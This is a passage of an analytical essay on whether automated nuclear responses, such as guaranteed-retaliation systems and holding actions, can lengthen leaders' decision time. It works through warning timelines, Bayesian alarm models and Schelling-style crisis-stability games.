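# Can automating a response give people more time to decide?

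## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An automated response is an action that a machine takes by itself when conditions that people chose in advance are met. For example, nuclear reactors shut themselves down when sensors register a fault, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far. People usually automate a response because a person would act too late. A less obvious reason is to give people more time to decide. People in a crisis often rush because they fear losing the chance to act at all. If a machine preserves that chance, they may no longer have that reason to rush.

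The simplest version of the claim is that leaders who know a response is assured don't have to act on the first alarm. They can wait for a reading from a second sensor, call the other side, or do nothing until the alarm turns out to be a fault.

The counterclaim is that a machine set to respond can act on an error before anyone can stop it. A duty officer who doubts an alarm can stall, ask somebody, or refuse, but a machine can do these things only if its designers built in a way to. An opponent who learns of the machine may also feel pressed to hurry. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, roughly agrees in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writing that speeding up nuclear decisions, or reducing the human part in a launch, probably brings more risk than benefit.

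Both claims can be true of the same machine, because one is about the minutes before a person decides and the other is about the errors that follow once a person has handed the decision over.

### Where the minutes go in a missile attack

The American arrangements for answering a nuclear attack are the best documented, and they show where the time pressure comes from. Only the president can order a launch, and according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Part of the arsenal consists of Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in fixed silos. A strike on the silos would destroy the missiles, so a president who wants to use them has to launch them before the attacker's warheads land.

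*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), written by a former Minuteman launch officer, says a missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive from the far side of the planet and about 15 from a submarine near the American coast. The time left to decide is this flight time minus the time taken by the following steps.

Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost immediately (Knight-Boyle, 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Warning crews then have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options, and Blair reports that this briefing may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. Once the president decides, the Pentagon's command centre takes about a minute to check the president's identity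 and send the order. The missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the launch crews receive it.

However, a missile that has just left its silo is still exposed to nearby nuclear explosions, so the more useful figure is the time until missiles reach a safe altitude. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a study by the research organisation RAND for the Air Force, cited an estimate of about seven minutes from the president's decision to that point, provided that the Air Force modified its launch procedures. The seven minutes include sending the order and firing the missiles, so subtracting those steps separately would count them twice.

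| Step | Missile from another continent (minutes) | Missile from a nearby submarine (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection by satellite | about 0 | about 0 |
| Assessment of the warning | 3 | 3 |
| Briefing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Order, launch and climb to a safe altitude | 7 | 7 |
| Left for thought | 19.5 | 4.5 |

The bottom row is a generous estimate because it uses the fastest time for every step and includes no time for waking the president or getting advisers on the line. Blair notes that in exercises and real incidents, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. The row also assumes that the president will act on satellite data alone. Ground radars provide an independent check because they work on a different physical principle, but they don't detect an ICBM until about ten minutes after launch. If the three-minute assessment starts then, the 19.5 minutes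 fall to 9.5.

Published estimates are at or below that level. Knight-Boyle cites experts who put the president's time at under ten minutes. Blair gives six minutes or less, and Ronald Reagan also used the figure of six minutes in a memoir. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates seem to differ mostly because the authors allow different amounts of time for confirming that the attack is real.

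That allowance matters a great deal because the assessment can overrun. In the two most frightening false warnings, according to an account quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, the crews needed eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the required three. With eight minutes in the right-hand column, the president's time to decide falls to minus half a minute. Builder and colleagues similarly found that a launch on assessment could save the Minuteman force from Soviet ICBMs, but that warning of a submarine attack would come too late.

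The flight time is even shorter if a submarine fires its missiles on a low, flattened path. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that it then becomes comparable to the time needed to launch an ICBM. They found that existing missiles could threaten bomber bases in this way at ranges up to about 2,000 kilometres, but that hitting hardened targets such as silos would take a manoeuvring warhead, which neither side's missiles carried.

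The seven-minute figure is open to dispute. The National Security Archive (2019) published a declassified Cold War study in which the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed 15 minutes for sending and carrying out the order. Blair, who had practised the procedure in the early 1970s, thought the study was mistaken and put the launch at three minutes at most. With the contractor's figure, a president who waited for radar would have a minute and a half to decide.

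Deliberation time is the time between a warning and the last moment when a human decision can still make a difference. In the table, it is the flight time minus the final seven minutes, which gives 23 minutes for the long flight and 8 for the short one. Crews and briefers use part of that time before the president can start thinking.

But this deadline applies only to the missiles in silos. A missile submarine on patrol is in no danger from an attack on Montana and can, as Blair puts it, wait months for direction. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses, points out that a president may always decline to launch, and that the decision becomes less urgent the more of the force would survive an attack. Survivable submarines don't solve the problem of losing the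 president, however. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if an attack kills the president first, getting a usable decision from a successor will be very difficult.

Leaders rush to decide because they fear that their missiles will be destroyed and that nobody will be left to command them. Putting missiles on submarines addresses the first fear without any automation, so extra time to decide counts as a benefit of automation only if forces that are harder to destroy would not have provided it anyway.

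### What people can hand over to a machine

A holding action is a reversible step that stops a situation from getting worse while people decide what to do. For example, when a bank's computer detects an unusual payment, it freezes the card and messages the owner. If the payment was genuine, the owner suffers some embarrassment at the till and has to make a phone call. Bombers can serve a similar purpose, although people rather than machines give the order. The planes can take off on a warning, which gets them out of danger, and then come back. An American planning study from around 1960 described this as an important advantage over missiles, which cannot be recalled.

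A guarantee of a later response works differently, because nothing has to happen now. Some email services let an owner arrange for a relative to receive the account's contents after several months without a login. The owner doesn't have to hand over the password today in case they die tomorrow, and logging in cancels the transfer. Guaranteed retaliation is the nuclear version, an arrangement that makes a later response likely even if leaders are dead or cut off. A state can seek it through predelegation, which means authorizing subordinates in advance to act under stated conditions, or through machinery such as the Soviet Perimeter system. Perimeter's builders intended it partly "to deter themselves", according to Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

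Whether the owner can cancel also affects how believable the threat is. A commitment is a step that makes a threat or promise believable by removing one's own freedom to back out. A guarantee that can be cancelled may still calm its owner, but an opponent who knows it can be cancelled may find the threat less convincing. Removing the option to cancel makes the threat more convincing but also makes a mistake harder to stop.

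An irreversible response is an action that nobody can undo once a machine has taken it. A car's airbag is a familiar example. Its sensors detect a crash and trigger the bag before the driver can think. This is worthwhile in a collision, but it gives the driver no more time to decide. The manufacturer's engineers made the decision years earlier, when they set the threshold for inflating the bag.

Only a holding action or a guarantee can therefore lengthen deliberation. In practice, a guarantee often ends in an irreversible response, and whether it lengthens deliberation then depends on what triggers that response. If a machine launches missiles as soon as satellites report an attack, the president has no time to deliberate. If it launches only after warheads have exploded and the leadership has fallen silent, the president can let the incoming missiles' whole flight time pass and still expect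 retaliation, and a faulty satellite cannot trigger a launch by itself.

### Faster analysis does not move the deadline

Automating the analysis of a warning is different from automating the response. Software might combine satellite and radar data, compare the pattern with past tests, and give the crews an answer in seconds. If it cut the three-minute assessment to nothing, the president would have 22.5 minutes in the long case and 7.5 in the short one, the submarine attack, where the gain is large. But the last useful moment would still fall seven minutes before impact, and anyone who feared losing the missiles then would be just as afraid.

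Better sensors likewise give earlier warning but do not move the deadline for a decision. The early American warning radars were expected to give about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and the satellites that came into service in the early 1970s gave nearly 30. Chambers and colleagues therefore list improved warning and better displays for decision-makers as one kind of remedy, and forces that can survive an attack as another.

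The minutes saved may also be wasted. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and Shanahan expects it to be worst under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, all of which are typical of a missile warning. A president who has three more minutes and a high-confidence assessment on the screen may accept the assessment right away and not use the extra time. The people who buy such systems also don't always want slower decisions. Shanahan quotes the commander of Strategic Command telling the Senate in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping the authority. Chambers and colleagues treat relief from time pressure only as a means to better decisions. By that standard, the number of minutes gained is weak evidence of a benefit unless we also know how people used them.

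### Other terms

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands. "Launch under attack" often means the same thing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, but Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waited for confirmation. The alternative is ride-out, which means absorbing an attack first and deciding on retaliation afterwards. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet defence officials saw ride-out as a way to give their leaders time to decide how to retaliate.

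A false alarm is a warning of an attack or fault that is not happening. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistakenly sent out a missile alert, and the agency's text message withdrawing it came 38 minutes later, which is longer than an ICBM takes to arrive. Chambers and colleagues also count the opposite error as a miscalculation, in which a president short of time fails to act on a real threat when acting would have helped.

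Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. It depends on what each side believes about the other's forces as well as its own. Shanahan gives the example of an AI system that could reliably find submarines at sea. The submarines' owner would lose confidence that it could retaliate later, so it would have more reason to shoot early. Escalation is a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict, whether intended or not. For example, a strike meant as a limited signal may kill far more people than its planners expected and draw a larger reply.

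### What can count as evidence

Formal models can show exactly when waiting is the better choice, given assumptions about how often alarms are false and how much harm delay does. Models with two opponents can also show how one side's guarantee changes the other's incentives. Neither kind can show that frightened people behave as the equations assume. Declassified records show what officials feared and which options they rejected, though some files remain secret. The history of retaliation systems shows what states were willing to build and where they kept a human in the chain, but no such system has been tested in a nuclear war.

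Experiments and war games let researchers watch people choose with and without an automatic backup, but the stakes are imaginary. Reactors, stock exchanges, missile defences, computer networks and AI agents provide records of machines that really acted, sometimes wrongly, which the history of nuclear weapons lacks. Most of these actions are easier to undo than a missile launch, so success in these fields only partly carries over to nuclear weapons. For each kind of evidence, it matters what the machine controlled, whether anyone could reverse its actions, and whether the people in charge used the time they had gained.

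## A model of one leader facing an uncertain alarm

Suppose a leader receives a warning of a nuclear attack and must either respond at once or hold back. Responding to a false alarm could start a war, while holding back during a real attack could leave the leader unable to respond. The better choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the alarm is to be real.

Call the probability that the alarm is real p, the harm of responding to a false alarm F, and the loss from holding back in a real attack L. L covers only what an immediate response would have saved, because the rest of the damage happens either way. Responding at once does harm F if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Holding back costs L if the attack is real, so its expected cost is pL. Responding at once is better only if pL is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

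p > F/(F + L)

For example, if F is 100 and L is 50, the threshold is 100/150, or 67%. A leader who thinks the alarm is 60% likely to be real should hold back, and one who thinks it is 75% likely should respond.

Now suppose a machine will deliver a later response with probability g. Holding back then causes the loss L only if the machine fails, so the expected loss falls to (1 − g)L and the threshold rises to F/(F + (1 − g)L). With g = 0.9, the expected loss falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold becomes 100/105, or about 95%.

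| Probability of a later response (g) | Loss from holding back | Threshold for responding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 99.5% |

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, applied the same threshold to the decision whether to launch an all-out attack on an opponent who might be about to attack first. He called it the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). The threshold rises as the outcome of striking second improves relative to that of striking first, and reaches 100% when the two are equally good. His ways of raising it, such as missile submarines, bombers kept in the air, and hardened or mobile missiles, involved no automation. Forces that are hard to destroy have the same effect in the formula as a guarantee.

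The 95% threshold holds only if a late response is as good as an immediate one. It may not be, because an immediate launch might destroy enemy missiles still in their silos. If a late response can recover only half of the loss, a 90% guarantee reduces L to 27.5 and the threshold is 78%. The leader estimates g, so even a reliable machine won't change the threshold if the leader distrusts it. A guarantee also makes no difference to a leader who sees no point in retaliating, because L is already zero and no alarm would justify a launch.

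When F is small, the formula supports acting on weak evidence. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes American warning procedures from 2011. For short-range missiles fired at forces abroad, the procedures put speed first and accepted more false reports, but warnings of an attack on North America had to be unambiguous. Troops who take shelter needlessly lose little, so F might be 1 instead of 100, and with L still at 50 the threshold falls to 2%. A holding action also has a low threshold because little is lost if the alarm is false.

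### How likely the alarm is to be real

The probability p depends on the quality of the sensor and on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions without an attack. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given occasion in peacetime is 1 in 100,000. Ten million occasions would then include 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. About 99 of every 10,100 alarms would be real, so p is about 1%.

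Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack is 1 in 100. Ten thousand occasions would then include 100 attacks. The sensor would again detect 99 of them but would give only about 10 false alarms, so p would be about 91%, even though the sensor has not changed.

A peacetime alarm at 1% is far below the thresholds for responding, which are 67% without a guarantee and 95% with one, so the leader should hold back in either case. A crisis alarm at 91% is between the two thresholds, so the leader should respond without a guarantee but wait with one. With these numbers, the guarantee changes the decision when the chance of an attack, as estimated before the alarm, is between about 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. Above that range, the leader should respond at once even with the guarantee.

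In the model, about ten of every eleven crisis alarms are real. Over eleven alarms, responding every time leads to one mistaken war, a loss of 100. Holding back every time leads to a loss of 10 × 50, or 500, without the guarantee and 10 × 5, or 50, with it. The guarantee therefore changes the best choice from responding to holding back, and halves the loss from 100 to 50.

People may not reason this way under pressure. They often treat a sensor that detects 99% of attacks as if its alarms were 99% likely to be real. In the peacetime example, this overstates the probability of a real attack by a factor of about 100. The display can make this mistake worse. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the siren and flashing red screen of a Soviet warning centre served to get operators' attention, but such alerts can also increase automation bias.

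If a second sensor with the same accuracy and unrelated errors also gave an alarm in peacetime, p would rise from 1% to about 91%, the same as for one sensor in a crisis. American procedures seem to have treated a crisis almost as if it were a second sensor. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair's account of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and a positive indication from any two was enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence was already positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce such a warning. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it would have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack.

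Bayes' rule supports giving some weight to a crisis. The danger is counting it twice, for example if operators lower their standard of evidence because of the tension and the leader then raises the probability the operators report for the same reason.

### When waiting pays

So far the leader has had to decide on the evidence already in hand. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to test a hypothesis one observation at a time. The tester stops as soon as the evidence crosses an upper or lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. An inspector may be able to reject a batch of shells after a few duds, without testing the whole sample. A missile warning adds a deadline to this procedure. As the deadline approaches, another reading becomes less likely to arrive in time, so the two limits move closer together. They meet at F/(F + L) when time runs out.

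In the crisis example, suppose the leader can wait for the second sensor. If it also gives an alarm, p rises from 91% to 99.99%. If it doesn't, p falls to about 9%. Responding only after confirmation would lead to a loss of about 5 over the eleven alarms, much less than the loss of 50 with the guarantee alone. Almost all of that 5 comes from the 1% of real attacks that the second sensor misses. The guarantee therefore adds little if a good second reading arrives in time, but a reading that arrives after the deadline doesn't help a leader without a guarantee.

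*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by an American naval officer, estimated when such a reading would arrive. A second type of sensor would confirm a launch 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after it happened. Marsh allowed three minutes to carry out an order, so a president facing an ICBM attack had to decide within 27 minutes of launch and would have the reading at least 17 minutes before that deadline. For a submarine missile with a 12-minute flight, the president had to decide within 9 minutes, and the reading could arrive anywhere from 3.5 minutes before the deadline to half a minute after it.

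False alarms also take time to clear. Barrett and colleagues assume that this time follows an exponential distribution, with an average most likely around 3.5 minutes. According to Marsh, the president would have at most 2.5 minutes to decide in a submarine attack and 20.5 minutes in an ICBM attack. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about 49% of false alarms would still be unresolved after the shorter time, but only 0.3% after the longer one. The exponential distribution is a mathematical convenience, and the true percentages could be higher if a few alarms take unusually long to clear.

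*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) gives a fuller model of the same problem, in which an intelligence analyst must decide in each period whether to alert a leader or wait for more signals. Every alert carries a penalty, whether it is true or false. The analyst incurs a larger penalty for a missed attack, which includes cases where the warning comes too late for the planned response. The model therefore depends on how much lead time the response needs. If it needs none, a late warning carries no extra penalty. A guarantee of retaliation works by shortening the lead time needed.

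Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to Pearl Harbor, where the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried a good deal of information that analysts misread. The absence of an expected signal can be equally informative in a missile warning. Marsh points out that if the predicted moment of impact passes and nothing explodes, there was probably no launch. This is the most decisive evidence a leader could get, but it always arrives after the last moment to fire silo-based missiles, so only a leader who can let that moment pass can use it.

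### Errors made by the machine

The calculation so far treats the machine as harmless when there is no attack. Suppose instead that without a machine, leaders launch wrongly in 10 out of 10,000 serious alarms. With the machine as a backup, they wait longer, and the number falls to 1. But the machine fires by mistake 2 out of every 10,000 times that somebody arms it. If leaders arm it once for each serious alarm, the total is 3 wrongful launches per 10,000 alarms instead of 10.

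This improvement may not last, because leaders who think the machine makes a crisis safer may also arm it over smaller scares. If they arm it ten times as often, it misfires 20 times and the total rises to 21, more than twice the total without the machine.

| Armings per serious alarm | Wrongful launches by leaders | Misfires | Total per 10,000 serious alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no machine) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
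| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The benefit disappears once the machine is armed 4.5 times for every serious alarm. If it stays armed all year, its builders would have to compare its misfires per year with the few serious alarms in which it might calm somebody.

Nobody could measure a misfire rate this low in advance. To be 95% confident that it was below 2 in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 realistic armings without a misfire. Borning (1988), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, argues that nuclear command systems can't be tested this way, because realistic conditions would require many periods of great international tension and high alert. A mathematical proof that the software is correct wouldn't be enough either, because it shows only that the program matches its specification. The people who write the specification may leave something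 out, as they did in 1960 when they didn't account for the rising moon in a warning system.

Safety devices can also introduce faults. The first space shuttle had four identical main computers so that the others could keep working if one failed. A software correction created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start up out of step, and this fault delayed the launch. Borning adds that program maintenance typically has a 20% to 50% chance of introducing a new error. An estimate of the misfire rate may therefore no longer be accurate after the next software update.

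### Published estimates of war by mistake

Several researchers have put real alarm data, mostly from NORAD's conference records, into models of this kind. Operators hold a first conference when one sensor system indicates a possible attack and a second if another type of sensor seems to confirm it. A third conference brings in the president. From 1977 to 1983, first conferences about possible threats rose from 43 to 255 a year. Second conferences took place six times in total, and no third conference is known to have taken place in the United States.

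Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. This estimate assumes that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a crisis, and it does not cover how often a crisis would occur.

Researchers using much the same data have reached very different results. In *Overlapping False Alarms*, Sennott (1988) calculated that a radar false alarm would begin before operators had cleared a satellite one about every 15 years, if each type of sensor produced 100 false alarms a year. Marsh put the expected wait for a similar coincidence at more than 19,000 years. The estimates differ mainly because Marsh counted only alarms that reached a second conference, about one a year, and the rate of coincidences rises roughly with the square of the number of alarms. Marsh also objected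 to earlier work by Sennott and Crissey in which an alarm that lasted too long led automatically to retaliation, because people could decide at every stage that the alarm was false. That objection seems fair. Both calculations, however, assume that errors in the two types of sensor are unrelated, and Sennott notes that clustered false alarms would make a coincidence more likely.

Marsh estimates a wait of at least one year for launch on warning with one type of sensor. The wait would be one year if the president believed every such alarm.

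Barrett and colleagues tried to model the whole sequence from false alarm to launch. They multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that one reaches the president and the chance that the president launches, then added the results for calm periods and crises. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. Their mean estimate of the chance that a false alarm starts a war between the United States and Russia is 2% a year, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never launch on a false alarm in calm periods, the mean falls to 1%.

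The same model also estimates how much extra time would reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, so that every missile had an intercontinental flight time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one country did so, it would fall to 0.5%. These reductions come from moving submarines rather than from automation, and the estimates assume that operators would use the extra minutes to find the fault.

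The model's most important input, the chance that a leader facing a false alarm would launch, is close to a guess. Nobody has ever launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader explicitly considered it, over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. In the appendix to their article, they therefore gave the chance of a launch in calm periods a distribution that averages one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so for those periods they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages one in two. A guarantee of later retaliation would reduce the risk mainly by lowering these two probabilities. Halving both would halve the estimated risk, but there are no data to show whether a guarantee would do that.

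History hardly constrains the answer. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without such a war rule out, at 95% confidence, only models with a best estimate above 8% a year. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50%, or about 1% a year, but this includes deliberate escalation and conventional wars that turn nuclear. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents but gave no overall probability, because experts disagree about how close each one came to war. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, sees promise in the method but warns that it is hard to transfer from nuclear power and spaceflight. Engineers have data on how often valves fail, but there are no comparable data on how presidents decide.

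These estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for judging how likely war is. Even in those comparisons, some results come from the method. When Barrett and colleagues assume fewer false alarms, their estimate of the risk falls by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms does. This is because the model then includes fewer past alarms that operators dismissed, and so less evidence that they would dismiss the next one.

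### What the model omits

A real leader has more than two options, such as ordering bombers to take off or having someone telephone the other capital. Advisers may disagree about p, and few people could put a number on F during a crisis. Ellsberg described a framework of this kind as "at most" a tool for "asking useful questions".

The model's largest omission is the opponent. It treats the chance of an attack as fixed before the alarm, but another government decides whether to attack, and may decide differently once it learns of the machine. The opponent may also have its own machine. In an essay published alongside Borning's in 1988, the Soviet engineer Boris Raushenbakh imagined two automated systems that each raise their readiness when danger signs appear and lower it when they disappear. He warned that the two together could be unstable even though each is stable by itself.

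## What models with two opponents add

When two governments face each other, each one's willingness to attack depends partly on what it expects the other to do. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and again in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980).

Schelling's example is a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so. Two nuclear powers are in the same position if each prefers peace to launching a successful surprise attack but would rather launch one than suffer one. A may attack because it fears an attack by B. B knows this and may attack first,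 which gives A another reason to attack, and so on.

Schelling built a game to test whether a small fear grows with every round, and found that it doesn't for players who calculate. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or a mistake, and both sides know these chances.

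If B's chance is 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 to A, and attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so A waits. B can do the same calculation and knows that A will choose to wait, so the only risk B faces is A's own chance of a mistake. If B's chance is 60%, waiting is worth only 0.1 to A and attacking is worth 0.2, so A attacks. B can predict this, so it attacks too.

When the chance of a mistaken attack is below 50%, the fear of being feared adds nothing to the original risk, but above 50% both sides are certain to attack. A machine that raises B's chance of a mistaken attack from 10% to 20% doubles the risk of an accident but doesn't change A's decision. A machine that raises it from 45% to 55% makes war certain. This result depends on both sides knowing the true figures, which they rarely would in a crisis.

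### When fear feeds on itself

The spiral does appear if people react to fear instead of calculating. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 2% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances start at 2%, rise to 3% and then 3.5% as each side reacts to the other, and settle at 4%. If each side adds 90% of the other's chance instead of half, they settle at 20%. If each adds all of it, the two chances keep rising until war is certain.

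A cabinet can behave like this even when every minister is calm. Ministers differ in how much danger they will accept before they vote to attack, and the result may depend on who happens to be in the room. As the danger rises, a majority for attacking becomes more likely.

Schelling found another way for the spiral to arise. Somebody has to decide how much evidence a warning system needs before it reports an attack. If the system needs less evidence, it will miss fewer real attacks but raise more false alarms. When A thinks an attack has become more likely, it has good reason to accept weaker evidence. That makes A more likely to attack by mistake, so B has good reason to accept weaker evidence as well. Schelling called such a system the "rational, mechanical counterpart of our nervousness". A machine that launches on warning also needs a threshold for evidence, and if its designers let that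 threshold vary with the level of tension, the spiral could run without anyone deciding to start it.

The effect can also go the other way. An opponent with a better warning system is harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake has worse consequences, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before attacking.

When each side chooses its own settings, both end up worse off than under settings they could have agreed on. If the sides are identical and the winner of a war gains as much as the loser loses, the best common arrangement in Schelling's model is to have no warning systems. A missed attack helps the attacker exactly as much as it hurts the victim, so detecting real attacks brings no net benefit to the two sides together, while false alarms start wars that neither wanted. The conclusion fails if winning by surprise is worth more than peace, because the warning systems then help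 stop each side from attacking.

### How a guarantee changes the opponent's choice

A simpler case has losses instead of gains. A loses 100 if B strikes first, 40 if A itself strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. If q is the chance that B will strike, A loses 100 × q on average by waiting. By striking, A loses 40 whatever B was going to do. A therefore strikes when q is above 40%. This threshold is the "critical risk" that Ellsberg described, seen from the opponent's side.

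If B is instead sure to retaliate, A loses 95 by striking first, so A should strike only when q is above 95%. In a crisis where A puts q at 50%, B's guaranteed retaliation changes A's choice from striking to waiting.

The guarantee may also lower q. If B no longer has to hurry, and A understands this, A has less to fear from B. Schelling made the same point that when forces can survive an attack, neither side is under much pressure to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. This is the best theoretical argument that one side's guarantee can give both sides more time.

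However, A responds to what it believes about B's system. If B keeps the system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, A still expects to lose 40 if it strikes first, and still attacks at 50%. If A thinks there is an even chance that the system exists, its expected loss is halfway between 40 and 95, so its threshold is 67.5%.

A system that can fire on an ambiguous signal adds the risk of a mistaken launch. Suppose that during the crisis there is a 50% chance that B's leaders will attack and a 40% chance that B's system will launch by mistake. If the two are independent, the probability that B doesn't fire is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, so q rises to 70%.

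| What A believes about B's system | Threshold for striking | A's estimate of q | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no system | 40% | 50% | Strike |
| Retaliation is certain, with no false launches | 95% | 50% | Wait |
| B has a system, but A doesn't know | 40% | 50% | Strike |
| Retaliation is certain, with a 40% chance of a false launch | 95% | 70% | Wait |
| The same, but A has an even chance of disabling the system first | 67.5% | 70% | Strike |

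In the fourth row A still waits, but its estimate of the chance of being attacked has risen from 50% to 70%, and war can start without anyone choosing it. The threshold doesn't reflect this higher risk because it measures only how tempted A is to strike. In the last row the temptation returns, because A has more to fear from waiting and some hope of destroying the machine.

A false-launch rate of 40% is far higher than any government would knowingly accept. A smaller rate would matter only if A were already close to its threshold. But A has to guess the rate, and its guess could be much too high.

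B's other weapons can cancel the benefit too. If B also buys missiles that are good at destroying A's forces in a first strike, A might lose 200 instead of 100 by waiting too long. The threshold then falls from 95% to 47.5%, and A strikes at 50% despite B's guarantee. Ellsberg gave the example of American missiles in Europe that were exposed to a Soviet first strike. They added little to retaliation because the Soviet Union could easily destroy them first, but they would have made an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union would therefore have needed to be less sure that America would attack before striking first.

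B can also strengthen its guarantee without automation by building more missiles. Schelling considered a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, where each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of the country's missiles. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. On these assumptions, large forces on both sides can be more stable than small ones.

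### Backing down

So far A has been able only to strike or wait. The usual argument about crisis stability is that a government that thinks war is coming may strike first, despite the terrible retaliation that would follow, because going first seems the least bad option. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, found this argument too narrow. He studied games of escalation in which each side knows the other's preferences, and showed that four conditions together make them completely stable even though striking first brings an advantage. That advantage is therefore only one of several factors that interact to make a crisis dangerous.

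Adding a third option to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose A can make a concession that means a loss of 10 but reduces the chance of attack from 50% to 10%. A's expected loss is then 10 from the concession plus 10 from the remaining risk, or 20. The expected loss is 50 if A waits and 40 if it strikes, so A concedes. Striking first is still much better than being struck, but neither side uses the advantage. An automatic system could remove the option of conceding if it kept treating A as a threat after A conceded.

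In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) looks at which side gives way. A state's resolve in this model is the largest risk of a nuclear attack that it will accept to prevail. If conceding means a loss of 10 and nuclear war means a loss of 100, resolve is 10%. When both sides know which has more resolve, the less resolute side gives way at once, because it would lose anyway and holding out would only add risk. Dangerous crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute.

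Protection can make a state more willing to risk war. If a missile defence halved the damage from a war from 100 to 50, a state that would lose 10 by conceding would accept a 20% risk of war instead of 10%. Its expected damage at the point of giving way would be the same, but war would be twice as likely. Powell concluded that an American missile defence, unless it was extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because the United States would press its interests harder. A guarantee of retaliation doesn't reduce the damage from a war, but it might still embolden a state that has one, which may feel safe from a surprise attack and push harder on smaller disputes. That would offset some of the safety that the higher threshold provided.

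### Automation as a threat

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. One driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash. This fails if the other driver doesn't see it or has just done the same.

A country that builds a machine to launch without asking anyone gives up the choice not to retaliate, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. This makes its threat believable even when a sane leader might not carry it out, since retaliating for a small provocation could mean national suicide. But it also makes that outcome certain if the opponent misunderstands the threat or cannot control its own troops.

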